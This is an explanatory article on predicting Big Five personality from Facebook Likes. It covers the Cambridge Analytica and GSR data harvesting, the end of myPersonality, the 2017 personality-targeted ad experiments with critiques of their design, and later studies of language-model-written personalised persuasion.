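The researchers also tested whose judgments best predicted 13 other things about the volunteers, including depression, impulsivity, physical health, field of study, substance use and political views. They fed each set of Big Five scores (the volunteers' own, the friends' and the computer's) into a regression for each outcome. The computer's scores predicted 12 of the 13 outcomes better than the friends' scores did, all except satisfaction with life. They also predicted Facebook activity, substance use, field of study and social network size better than the volunteers' own scores did.

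This is the best reply to the complaint that the computer only learned to imitate a questionnaire, but it is weaker than it looks because most of the outcomes were also self-reported. Someone who plays down their drinking in a survey may also exaggerate their self-discipline in a personality test. Youyou and colleagues recognise this, and argue that it should have favoured the volunteers' own scores, which makes the computer's four wins more striking. Their argument is reasonable, since shared habits of answering would make a person's own reports agree more closely. Facebook activity is an exception because Facebook records it, but a model that works from Likes should be good at predicting how much someone uses Facebook.

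The model was trained only to reproduce the volunteers' own scores, so it is puzzling that its predictions did better than those scores on four outcomes. If the predictions were just the volunteers' scores with some random error added, they would predict every outcome worse. For example, if people's own scores correlate at 0.20 with an outcome, the computer's would correlate at about 0.20 × 0.56, or 0.11. To do better than the volunteers' scores, the predictions must contain something the questionnaire missed.

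Likes may reflect a person's real character better than the person's own description does. Alternatively, the predicted scores may carry information that isn't about personality. Art students probably Like a lot of galleries and painters, so a model may predict high openness for art students in general, including the unadventurous ones. The predicted score would then be a better indicator of what someone studies than their real openness is. Age and gender could affect the scores in the same way. Counting the outcomes that the computer predicted better doesn't show which explanation is right, and the second is mundane enough that it should be ruled out first.

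Sherman has a different objection, that a Like is itself a kind of self-description. People who say they like Starbucks are reporting on themselves, just as they are when they say they are outgoing, so the study linked two sets of self-reports. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the computer has some hidden insight. But it doesn't make the privacy problem smaller, because people who tell Facebook they like Starbucks don't know they are also telling it how anxious they are.

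Sherman also wanted to know whether Likes predict a person's reputation, meaning how others see them, and how well they do their job. He thought the 2015 data showed only a weak link with reputation, and in 2018 he knew of no studies on job performance. These questions matter because Youyou had already suggested in the Cambridge announcement that recruiters could use such predictions to match candidates to jobs, and that people might consult them when choosing a career or a romantic partner. The study did not test whether anyone would choose better as a result. The researchers conceded that people may remain better judges of traits that leave no digital footprint or that take "subtle cognition" to detect, which seem to include much of what matters in a partner.

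### The pooled evidence in 2024

*Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), a much larger review, seemed to reverse the result. It pooled research on human judges and computer predictions in two separate meta-analyses. The human judges had rated 24,124 people in 30 independent samples, and their ratings correlated with people's own scores at between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness. The computer predictions, taken from 42 studies reporting 534 correlations, had an overall correlation of 0.30 with people's own scores. On these figures, the average human judge does better than the average model on every trait.

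The 2015 result for friends, 0.49, is well within the human range, but the computer's 0.56 is unusual, at nearly twice the pooled average. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* reports a similar average, 0.34, for studies of Facebook data alone. Most attempts to predict personality from online data have therefore been much less accurate than the widely reported 2015 one.

That still doesn't show that friends would beat a good model, because the two pools contain different people, questionnaires and amounts of evidence. A friend usually draws on years of acquaintance. A model in the other pool might have had only a few dozen posts or data from a phone, and might have been trained on a few hundred people, compared with tens of thousands for the 2015 model. Suppose half the computer studies had very little data per person and reached 0.15, while the other half had plenty and reached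 0.45. The pool would average 0.30, so friends at 0.45 would seem far ahead even though they only matched the better half.

On average, each study also contributed nearly 13 of the 534 correlations. Computer scientists often try several methods on the same data and report all of them, including those that work badly, whereas a friend fills in a form once. Hinds and Joinson used a multilevel method, which accounts for similarity between results from the same study. But an average of everything researchers have tried is still lower than what they could achieve with the best method, which is the one someone would choose to use on real people.

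In the 2015 comparison, the computer was especially accurate for openness. Guilford reported the explanation that people show openness through their interests and values, which are many small clues that computers can combine but people struggle with. The 2024 review casts doubt on this explanation because its human judges rated openness more accurately than any other trait, so friends apparently pick up those clues too.

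Comparing friends and the computer directly requires a friend's rating and a computer prediction for the same people, both measured against the same questionnaire. Only 1,919 of the 86,220 volunteers in the 2015 study had both kinds of judgment.

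## Cambridge Analytica and the end of the myPersonality data

By the time the comparison with friends and spouses came out in January 2015, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already paid another Cambridge psychologist, Aleksandr Kogan, to apply the same idea to American voters. Kogan was a lecturer who studied kindness and well-being. The British firm SCL had set up Cambridge Analytica in December 2013 to work on US elections, with Alexander Nix as chief executive and money from the Republican donor Robert Mercer. Nobody has shown that the company ever held the myPersonality data, but outside researchers lost access to the data within weeks of the scandal in 2018.

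### The failed negotiations

Everyone agrees that SCL wanted the myPersonality data in early 2014 and didn't get it, but Kogan and the two men who ran the app give different accounts of how the talks ended.

Kogan gave his version to a committee of British MPs in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018). A PhD student introduced him in February 2014 to Christopher Wylie, who represented SCL, and Kogan introduced Wylie to Stillwell. Stillwell considered SCL's request for a few months, then refused because he had told users he was collecting the data for academic purposes. Kogan, Kosinski and Stillwell then offered to make personality predictions for SCL, for which Kosinski and Stillwell already had a model. Kogan wrote that SCL dropped the other two when they asked for $500,000.

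Kosinski's version appears in Grassegger (2016), a magazine investigation in *Cambridge Analytica exposed*. At first Kogan would not say whom he was asking for. Kosinski and his colleagues considered the offer, which would have brought their institute a lot of money, until Kogan named SCL and Kosinski read on its website that it managed elections. When Kosinski then discovered that Kogan had registered a company to do business with SCL, he broke off contact and told the institute's director. Stillwell and Kosinski say on their project website that they turned Kogan down, but they don't mention a price.

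Both sides had reasons to present themselves well, and both versions may be partly true, since people can quote a price for a job and later object to the client. The dates suggest that the refusal was not immediate. Kogan registered his company, Global Science Research (GSR), on 29 May 2014, so if that discovery ended the contact, the talks had lasted about three months.

Kogan had some myPersonality data. Stillwell and Kosinski say that he and his students used it for academic projects in 2013 and 2014, and that he had to delete it in 2014. They say he assured the university that he had deleted it and had never used it for SCL. The only evidence for either claim is Kogan's word. But he had little need for the old data, because SCL was about to pay for a new, larger set.

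### An app that collected friends' data

Kogan already had a Facebook app, which he had built for his laboratory's research and used with 5,000 to 15,000 survey participants. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends if the friends' privacy settings let the user see it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, immediately for new apps and after a year for existing ones. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2019) against Cambridge Analytica, this grace period made Kogan an appealing partner.

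On 4 June 2014, GSR and SCL signed a contract for personality scores on Facebook users in 11 states. Kogan renamed the app and replaced its terms of service, dropping the references to academic use. The new terms, which he says Wylie supplied, allowed GSR to sell the data and use it for any purpose. That summer the survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans to answer questions for three or four dollars each and then give the app access to their Facebook accounts. Kogan says this cost SCL about $800,000, which at those rates would cover 200,000 to 270,000 people, consistent with the FTC's count of 250,000 to 270,000.

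Half of the participants at first refused to give the app access to their Facebook profiles. The organisers then added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each participant's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile, and the FTC based its main deception charge on this.

According to the FTC, Kogan trained an algorithm to predict participants' survey answers from their Likes, then ran it on the Likes of their friends, who had not taken the survey. Each score came with a confidence level that depended on the number of Likes, and he generally wanted at least 10. In the 2015 study, 10 Likes were enough to match a work colleague's judgment of personality. GSR and SCL then matched the scored people to voter records by name, date of birth and location. The surveys had also asked about politics,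 so a voter's record could include predictions of party, turnout and party loyalty as well as the Big Five traits.

GSR delivered the data in stages, starting with about 2.1 million voters in autumn 2014, according to the closing letter from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020). In early 2015 GSR added the other 39 states, with fewer personality scores, and SCL paid it £230,000. SCL also asked which people had Liked any of about 500 pages it had chosen. Kogan says this was only about 4% of each friend's Likes, and that SCL never received the rest. The ICO's inventory of SCL's holdings in September 2015 supports him, listing 570 data points on Likes for each of 30 million people. Wylie's company, Eunoia, received all the American data.

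### From the *Guardian* to the *Observer*

The story broke on 11 December 2015, when Harry Davies of the *Guardian* reported that Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using psychological profiles built from Facebook data. Other sites covered it within hours, for example in *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015). Kogan told the *Guardian* that he had gathered at most a couple of thousand survey answers per client, a remark The Intercept cited in 2017. The Qualtrics figures show that this was misleading, even if he meant only the surveys he ran elsewhere. Facebook demanded that Kogan and SCL delete the data but did not tell the people it came from.

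In March 2018, Wylie told *The Observer* that the company had built models to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons". *The New York Times* published an account at the same time. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica just before the reports appeared, and by May the company had filed for bankruptcy.

News reports gave very different numbers of affected people, mostly because they were counting different things.

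| Number | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 to 270,000 | Americans who answered the survey and let the app in | FTC |
| About 30 million | US voters whose data reached SCL | ICO, Kogan |
| More than 50 million | Profiles collected, as first reported in 2018 | The Observer |
| 50 to 65 million | Friends of the people who used the app | FTC |
| Up to 87 million | Everyone in the world whose data the app may have collected, as Facebook estimated | ICO |

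Each participant exposed between 185 and 260 other people, based on the FTC's figures. This is plausible because the median user in the 2013 study had 204 friends. SCL's payment to Qualtrics works out to less than three cents per voter.

### What came from the 2013 study

Kogan took the central idea of the 2013 paper, which was to train a model on people who have taken a test and then use it to score people who haven't. The FTC calls the process "inspired by" the Cambridge research. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel had warned in 2013 that someone could apply such a model to large numbers of people without their consent. They had scored only volunteers, whose test results they could check.

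The FTC's complaint also credits the researchers with the claim that Likes could be used to judge someone's personality better than a spouse could, and dates the company's interest to late 2013 or early 2014. That claim wasn't published until January 2015, after GSR had delivered its first scores, so it can't have inspired the contract.

Kogan did not need the Cambridge team's data, and he denies copying its model. In an email to the media scholar Matthew Hindman, who described it in The Conversation in 2018, Kogan called his technique "a multi-step co-occurrence approach". He said it was not exactly singular value decomposition, which he thought struggled when some users had far more Likes than others, but confirmed that it worked similarly, by compressing the Likes into fewer dimensions. The details may well have been his own, but the general approach was public.

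After Grassegger's article, Cambridge Analytica replied that it had had no dealings with Kosinski, did not use the same methodology, did not use data from Facebook and had hardly used psychographics (personality profiling). Kosinski would agree that they had no dealings. The claim about methodology is true of the technical details at most. The claim about Facebook data was false, or at least careless, because the ICO found that staff were still deleting a database called "kogan_import" in April 2017, months after the reply. That same month, Nix signed a certificate telling Facebook that all the data was gone.

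### How accurate the scores were

Kogan told Hindman that the predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.3 for every personality trait. He had an obvious interest in making his work look harmless, but the figure is believable. It equals the average that Hinds and Joinson found across 42 studies and is a little below the 2013 study's results for openness and extraversion.

Kogan's public statements were far harsher. He told the MPs it was "scientifically ridiculous" to think the data was accurate, as Guernsey Press' *Facebook data in Cambridge Analytica row ‘highly inaccurate’, says academic* (2018) reported. In the written evidence he estimated that GSR had got all five traits right for about 1% of people and all five wrong for about 6%. He did not define "right", but his estimates are consistent with sorting people into low, medium and high thirds on each trait. With a correlation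 of 0.3, the prediction would fall in the correct third 42% of the time, against 33% for guessing. If the traits were independent, it would be right on all five for 0.42⁵, or 1.3% of people, and wrong on all five for 0.58⁵, or 6.6%. Guessing would give 0.4% and 13%.

So "six times more likely to be wrong than right" is a fair description of a weak model, but it sounds worse than it is, because predicting all five traits correctly is hard. Advertisers also don't need to do that. To target anxious people, they need to predict only one trait, and the predictions only have to be right on average across a large audience. With a correlation of 0.3, the tenth of voters with the highest predicted neuroticism would average about half a standard deviation higher in actual neuroticism than everyone else.

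Kogan added that the scores were better than random guesses but worse than assuming that everyone was average. This is consistent with a mistake Samson examined in the thesis that Kogan supervised, which is to stretch predictions until they vary as much as real scores. With a correlation of 0.3, stretching raises the error from 0.91 to 1.4, on a scale where assuming that everyone is average gives 1 and random scores give 2. So GSR's scores contained a little useful information, but their form made them less accurate.

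Hindman's main point was that the focus on personality scores was misplaced. A model that predicted personality this well would predict party much better, since the 2013 models, which reached similar correlations for personality, distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85. Voters described in a sales presentation as neurotic and closed to experience might be listed in a campaign's files as older Republican men with less education. Hindman thought the model was a valuable campaign tool, although the company had sold it as something else.

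The political scientist Eitan Hersh doubted even that. Hersh (2018) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* that campaigns already know most voters' age, gender and neighbourhood from public records, and in many states their party. He gave the example of boat ownership, which is correlated with voting Republican but adds almost nothing once a campaign knows that a voter is a 55-year-old white man in a wealthy Republican seaside town. He allowed that Facebook data could help in states that don't register voters by party. Both arguments are right within limits. Likes can reveal a person's party to someone who knows nothing else about them, but a campaign with a voter file already knows a lot about each voter.

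Hersh also said that getting known supporters to vote is fairly easy, while changing people's minds is much harder. Someone open to persuasion one day may not be the next, and the effect of an advertisement fades quickly. Campaigns can learn what gets supporters to vote because turnout is public, but the secret ballot hides whether persuasion worked. In Hersh's experiments with Brian Schaffner, voters who received a message meant for another group punished the candidate, often enough to cancel the gains from the voters it suited. The models of race that Hersh had studied were wrong for 25% to 30% of the voters they labelled black or Hispanic, and he expected personality to be harder to predict than race.

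Hersh called this scepticism, not proof. He had seen no evidence from the company or anyone else that its strategy worked, and said a controlled experiment could have settled the matter. Researchers have since run experiments on Facebook advertisements matched to personality, though without Cambridge Analytica's scores.

### Sales talk and the 2016 campaign

Much of the company's reputation comes from Nix's presentations. In September 2016 he told an audience in New York that the company had a model to predict the personality of every American adult, and showed two advertisements for gun rights. The one for neurotic, conscientious voters showed a burglar's hand smashing a window, and the one for agreeable, traditional voters showed a man and a child shooting ducks at sunset. Investigators who later examined the company's computers found that its methods were more ordinary than he had suggested.

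| What the company said | What others found |
|---|---|
| It had "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million adults | The ICO's list has 3,000 points on 100 million people and about 500 on 160 million, and it suspected exaggeration |
| It had profiled the personality of all 220 million adults | GSR had scored about 30 million |
| Its approach was "revolutionary" | SCL mostly used free, standard software libraries, and the ICO saw nothing proprietary |
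| Its Ripon software would help Cruz target voters | The tool did not exist when the company sold it, according to *Mother Jones* |

The last two rows need some qualification. Fortune (2018) repeated the *Mother Jones* report about Ripon, but the ICO found that a Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, had been building canvassing software under that name since early 2014, so Cruz's staff may have bought unfinished software rather than software that didn't exist. Using standard tools is not a sign of failure, since Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used them too. Stronger evidence of failure is that Cambridge Analytica's own staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried about what their managers were telling the public. The ICO also thought that accuracy on new people was "likely much lower" than on the people whose data had trained the models, though it gave no measurement.

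SCL held the scores and meant to use them for political advertising. Its analysts used GSR's data in further models of partisanship, applied the results to everyone in their database and looked for groups of similar voters to target. The Texas Tribune (2018) found federal records of more than $5.8 million in payments from the Cruz campaign, and Nix publicly described using personality scores for Cruz. There is less evidence about Donald Trump's campaign, which hired the firm in the summer of 2016. The ICO suspected that some of the data had played a part in the presidential election, but could not determine from the files whether any campaign had used particular GSR data. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told a US Senate subcommittee that there was "almost no chance" the data could have helped a campaign, and argued that Facebook's own advertising tools would have worked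 better.

The ICO found that the GSR data can't have influenced Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data SCL received covered American voters. SCL's only related work for the Leave.EU campaign was a limited analysis of the UK Independence Party's membership data. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times (2020) that the ICO's letter was too narrow and ignored, for example, a television report on how Trump's campaign had tried to keep African Americans from voting. That allegation is serious, but it doesn't bear on whether the personality scores worked, because a campaign can discourage black voters without them.

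### Penalties and settlements

In July 2019, Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms made from it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* in December 2019 treated the allegations as undisputed facts. The FTC's account of the scoring is detailed, and the ICO's examination of seized computers supports much of it, but the account was never tested at trial.

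In Britain, Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, a court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an order from the ICO, and Nix accepted a seven-year ban on acting as a company director. Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed in 2022 to pay $725 million to settle a class action by American users, and in 2024 agreed to pay A$50 million to settle with Australia's privacy regulator. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a shareholders' suit in July 2025. All these cases concerned how Facebook and its partners handled data, and none required a court to decide whether the personality scores had changed any votes.

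### The closing of myPersonality

Facebook began investigating other apps after the March 2018 reports, and suspended myPersonality on 7 April. Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing its data the same month. They said they did so because of the growing burden of maintaining the data, vetting projects and complying with regulations.

In May, *New Scientist* reported that the data had been open to almost anyone for four years. More than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions had registered to use it. One of them, a computer science professor at the University of Michigan, had shared a username and password with students in a public file on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Newsweek's *Facebook Data*, anyone could find working login details with a single web search, and it was nearly impossible to trace who had used them. Stillwell and Kosinski closed the account when they learned of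 it in April, and say that it was the only such lapse in nine years.

The data had no names in it, but each person had an ID that linked their test results to their age, gender, location and, for some, their status updates. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum told *New Scientist* that someone could easily undo the anonymisation, and *Varsity*, Cambridge's student newspaper, explained that an automated search could have re-identified millions of people, since a distinctive public post can be traced to the person who wrote it. The terms promised that nobody could trace the data back to an individual, but Stillwell and Kosinski could not keep that promise once they shared the posts themselves. Nobody has reported that anyone used the exposed login to identify people.

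In August, Facebook banned myPersonality, the second app it had banned after Kogan's, and began notifying about 4 million people. It accused the makers of refusing an audit and of sharing information with researchers and companies with only limited protection. Stillwell denied refusing an audit and called the ban "purely cosmetic", since the app had not run since 2012. In KQED's *Developer of myPersonality App Fires Back Against Facebook's Allegations*, he said Facebook had certified the app in 2009, paid for him to attend a workshop on research with its data in 2011, and invited Kosinski to present their findings at its headquarters in 2015. He had a good case that Facebook had long known about the app's research, but this didn't answer the complaint about security.

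The charge of commercial use remains unresolved. SC Magazine, summarising the *New Scientist* investigation, reported that Stillwell and Kosinski had offered data sets to businesses for advertising through a firm called Cambridge Personality Research. They say they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose, although they admit building some prototype products. Both statements might be literally true, because they could have offered data without selling it, and a product could use predictions without handing over the data behind them.

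### Consent and the loss of Likes

The myPersonality project had treated people better than GSR did. Its users had opted in and could have refused without losing anything. GSR paid people for access and misled them about what it would collect. In 2015, the University of Cambridge's ethics reviewers rejected Kogan's application to use the GSR data in academic research.

Kogan argued in his defense that broad consent was normal. In his Senate testimony he noted that Facebook's own terms gave it sweeping rights over what users posted, and that people could sign up without ever seeing them. He proposed that companies ask for consent to each specific use in advance and explain the risks. These sensible suggestions would have helped only the quarter of a million people who took the survey. Their tens of millions of friends had agreed to nothing beyond a default privacy setting. Half of the people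 GSR did ask refused, even though it offered to pay them.

Better consent forms would not fully solve the problem, even if GSR had not collected the friends' data. A model needs a few hundred thousand volunteers to train on, but it can then make predictions about anyone whose Likes its owner can see. The volunteers' quiz answers can therefore help someone estimate the personalities of people who had no say in whether the volunteers took part. The Cambridge Psychometrics Centre accepts this and holds that nobody should have predictions made about them without their prior informed consent. Under that rule, GSR would have needed the friends' own consent, whatever the survey participants had signed.

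The scandal also made this research harder. Likes had been private by default since 2013, apps lost access to friends' data in 2015, and by August 2018 Facebook had suspended more than 400 apps and was ending apps' access to the data of users who had not opened them for 90 days. Clark and Provost could check the 2013 models in 2016 only because Stillwell and Kosinski shared a later version of the same data. Outsiders now have no legitimate way to get that data and repeat the check.

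Hersh told the senators that independent researchers needed more access to Facebook's data, and supported a plan by Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford to arrange it under the supervision of ethics boards. The plan depended on Facebook's cooperation, which Hersh thought might be hard to get because evidence that targeted advertising doesn't work would hurt the company's business, while evidence that it does would raise fears of manipulation.

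## Advertisements matched to personality: the 2017 experiments

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) reports experiments with Facebook advertisements for three real products. Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School led the work, with Kosinski, Stillwell and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. The 2013 and 2015 studies had only predicted personality, while these experiments tested psychological targeting, which means choosing or wording a message to suit the inferred personality of the person who will see it. Anyone can buy advertisements on Facebook, so the researchers could run the tests without asking the company for data. The paper was published four months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

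Laboratory studies had already found that people respond better to a message that suits their personality. In one, people were more interested in buying a mobile phone after reading a sales message tailored to their personality profile. But those studies were mostly small, relied on questionnaires and often measured what people said they would do, whereas Matz and colleagues counted clicks and sales.

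### Choosing an audience by its Likes

Facebook let advertisers target people by their interest in particular pages, but not by personality. The myPersonality data contained both Likes and scores on the 100-statement questionnaire, so the researchers could calculate the average extraversion of each page's fans. They kept pages with at least 400 fans whose average scores on the other four traits were close to normal, then chose the eight with the most extraverted fans and the eight with the most introverted. The first group included "Making People Laugh" and the band Slightly Stoopid, and the second included "Stargate" and "Computers". For openness they used ten pages at each end, including "Philosophy" at the high end and "Farm Town", a Facebook game, at the low end.

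This sorted people only roughly. Fans of the extraverted pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but fans of the introverted ones averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about 42% of the "introverted" audience were more extraverted than the average user. Facebook's system couldn't require a person to like several of the pages, so liking one was enough to put someone in the audience. Matz and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate because a model using a person's whole list of Likes would sort people more accurately.

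The researchers never saw any individual's data because Facebook reported only totals for each group. They point out that the method can still expose individuals. If a company aims a link at people who like pages associated with introversion, anyone who follows the link unknowingly reveals to the company that they are probably introverted. With audiences as mixed as those in the experiments, that guess would often be wrong.

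### Three campaigns

The first campaign ran for a week and advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. Entrepreneur's *Your Facebook Likes Can Tell Advertisers If You’re an Introvert or Extrovert* describes one for extraverts, which showed women at a party with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts, which showed a woman on her own with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each audience saw both kinds, so the researchers could compare matched with mismatched advertisements.

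The second campaign, for a crossword app in the United States, did the same with openness. The third, for a bubble-shooting game, was aimed at the company's existing audience of women aged 35 and over who were connected with similar games. The myPersonality data suggested that these women were less extraverted than average, by 0.25 standard deviations. They saw either the company's usual text, "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!", or a quieter one, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

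| Product and audience | Advertisement | People reached | Clicks | Purchases or installs | Per 100,000 reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, introverts | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Beauty, introverts | Extraverted | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Beauty, extraverts | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Beauty, extraverts | Introverted | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |
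| Crossword, low openness | Low openness (matched) | 18,210 | 296 | 174 | 956 |
| Crossword, low openness | High openness | 8,926 | 112 | 37 | 415 |
| Crossword, high openness | High openness (matched) | 29,277 | 427 | 140 | 478 |
| Crossword, high openness | Low openness | 27,763 | 295 | 149 | 537 |
| Bubble game, introverts | Introverted (matched) | 209,480 | 1,537 | 784 | 374 |
| Bubble game, introverts | Standard | 324,770 | 1,830 | 1,053 | 324 |

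The reach adds up to about 3.75 million, which the paper's abstract gives as over 3.5 million.

In the beauty campaign, 238 women bought something after seeing a matched advertisement and 152 after seeing a mismatched one, from groups of almost equal size. Matching therefore produced 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10, or 54% more. The retailer gained one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women it reached with matched advertisements. Reaching them was cheap, though, and advertising cost about £8 per purchase with matched advertisements and £13 with mismatched ones.

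The click rate was 0.33% for both matched and mismatched advertisements. The magazine Entrepreneur reported that introverts were more likely to click on advertisements designed for introverts, but introverts clicked slightly more often on those designed for extraverts.

Matching the advertisement to personality raised the share of people who clicked on it from 1.11% to 1.52%, and the share who installed the crossword app from 0.51% to 0.66%. All of the gain in installs came from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement meant for the other group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the bubble game, the quieter text raised installs from 0.32% to 0.37%.

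The abstract's figures, "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases", are the best results from two different campaigns. The increase in clicks came from the crossword app's campaign, and the increase in purchases came from the beauty retailer's, where clicks did not change.

### Compared with what?

Byron Sharp, a professor of marketing science, and his colleagues objected that the experiments never compared targeted advertising with untargeted advertising, and that some of the advertisements may have been better than others. In the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal*, Sharp also wrote that, "rather inconveniently", the highest click rate in the beauty campaign came from showing extraverted advertisements to introverts.

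The mismatched advertisements drew 73 more clicks than the matched ones, among more than 1.5 million women. This difference matters little because it is well within what chance would produce, and the retailer cares more about sales than clicks.

The complaint about the comparison is much stronger, and the table's figures support it. A retailer that doesn't target by personality would show everyone the better advertisement, rather than showing each person the mismatched one. The introverted advertisements sold 13.6 items per 100,000 women across both audiences. Matching raised this to 15.1, a gain of 11% instead of 54%, and with so few purchases the 11% gain could be due to chance.

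For the crossword app, the advertisement designed for people low in openness did best in both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have produced at least as many installs as matching. The bubble game had only one audience, so the main result can't show whether extraverts would have liked the quieter text just as much. Matz and colleagues say their supplementary material contains evidence that the quieter text was not just better overall.

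The researchers tested whether an advertisement's effect depended on its audience, and in both of the first two campaigns it did, by more than chance would explain. But part of the gap between matched and mismatched messages may arise because mismatched messages do worse than neutral ones. The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) included a neutral message, which the beauty campaign lacked. Mismatched appeals consistently raised less than neutral ones, while matched appeals raised more than neutral ones in only one of two studies.

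The audiences may also have differed in ways other than personality. "Farm Town" players already play games on Facebook, which might explain why the low-openness audience so readily installed a crossword app. The researchers controlled for age, and for gender in the crossword campaign, but they couldn't control for hobbies because they had used hobbies to select the audiences.

### Who Facebook showed the advertisements to

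An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which members of it see the advertisement by auctioning each free space on a user's screen. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because platforms also weigh an advertisement's content and its relevance to the user, in formulas advertisers can't see. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2021) point out that comparing the two is then no longer a randomised test.

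Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that this made it hard to conclude that the matching had caused the extra sales. Suppose, for example, that the wording makes no difference, and that any advertisement for the shop leads 30 in 100,000 keen online shoppers to buy something, but only 5 in 100,000 other women. Both kinds of advertisement go to the introverted audience. The first few buyers from the introverted advertisement happen to be keen shoppers, so the system shows that advertisement to more women like them.

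| Advertisement | Keen shoppers reached | Their purchases | Other women reached | Their purchases | Total purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 40,000 | 12 | 60,000 | 3 | 15 |
| Extraverted | 20,000 | 6 | 80,000 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose every woman would have behaved the same way whichever advertisement she saw. The introverted advertisement could still seem to sell 50% more to introverts, close to the gap in the real campaign, if it happened to reach more of the keen shoppers among them. If the extraverted advertisement also happened to reach more of the keen shoppers among extraverts, matching would seem to work in both audiences.

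Delivery can even reverse the result of a test, which *The A-B Test Deception* calls a "Simpson's reversal". Suppose advertisement A sells to 40 in 100,000 keen shoppers and 6 in 100,000 other people, while advertisement B sells to 30 and 5. A sells better to both groups. But if keen shoppers make up 10% of the people who see A and 50% of those who see B, A sells to 9.4 in 100,000 people overall and B to 17.5. The advertiser, who can't see which users are keen shoppers, will pick B.

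In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and colleagues agreed that such systems could undermine field studies in general, but thought this unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. The pattern helps their case, because in the beauty campaign the kind of advertisement that did better changed with the audience. If Facebook had simply found better customers for one kind, that kind should have done better in both audiences.

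Delivery could, however, have favoured the matched advertisements by accident, without a consistent bias. If it was equally likely to favour either advertisement in each audience, it would have favoured the matched one in both audiences a quarter of the time. In the crossword campaign it would have needed to do so in only one audience, because matching worked in only one. But the bias would have to be large, with twice the share of keen shoppers in my example's first row as in its second. Delivery might also have hidden part of a real effect, for instance by finding the most sociable women in the "introverted" audience and showing them the party advertisement.

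Controlling for age and gender can't settle whether the two advertisements reached different kinds of people, because Facebook doesn't tell advertisers which users are keen shoppers. Facebook did deliver the crossword advertisements unevenly. Among people low in openness, the advertisement meant for them reached 18,210 and the other reached 8,926. That gap alone doesn't prove that the two audiences differed.

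Later evidence suggests that the problem is common. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025), two of whom work for Facebook's parent company, examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared advertisements on its platforms, and found clear differences between the advertisements' audiences. They describe these differences as intentional, because the system is meant to find the right users for each advertisement. They found no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with a random group who saw none of it. Such tests measure whether advertising works at all, but they don't ensure that two different advertisements reach similar people.

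The phrase "highly unlikely" in the reply's title therefore seems too strong. Delivery is a less convincing explanation for the beauty campaign than for the other two, but the researchers could not rule it out for any of them. To do so, they would have needed Facebook to pick each person first and then choose the advertisement at random, which only the platform could have arranged. The cause may not matter to a retailer as long as the combination sells more, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a message can exploit a person's character.

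### Political messages and text written by language models

Researchers who recruit their own participants can avoid the delivery problem by randomly assigning what each person reads. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. They also showed that a language model could write such advertisements automatically, whereas Cambridge Analytica's staff would have had to write each version by hand.

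In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write messages for particular psychological profiles. Across seven small experiments with 1,788 people, the personalised messages had more influence than the others. The topics ranged from consumer products to political appeals, and the profiles included political ideology as well as personality. Most of the evidence was again about how persuasive people found a message, although some experiments also asked how much they would pay.

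People's ratings of a message don't reliably predict what they do after reading it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. Participants' trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-based models wrote advertisements for particular kinds of customer. These matched human-written advertisements in relevance and appeal, but that does not show they would sell as much.

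Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies in which some people saw a pop-up telling them that a political advertisement was targeted at their personality. The targeted advertisements kept their advantage, so warning labels do not seem to solve the problem. The advantage may be small, though, since a later meta-analysis of psychological targeting found negligible effects.

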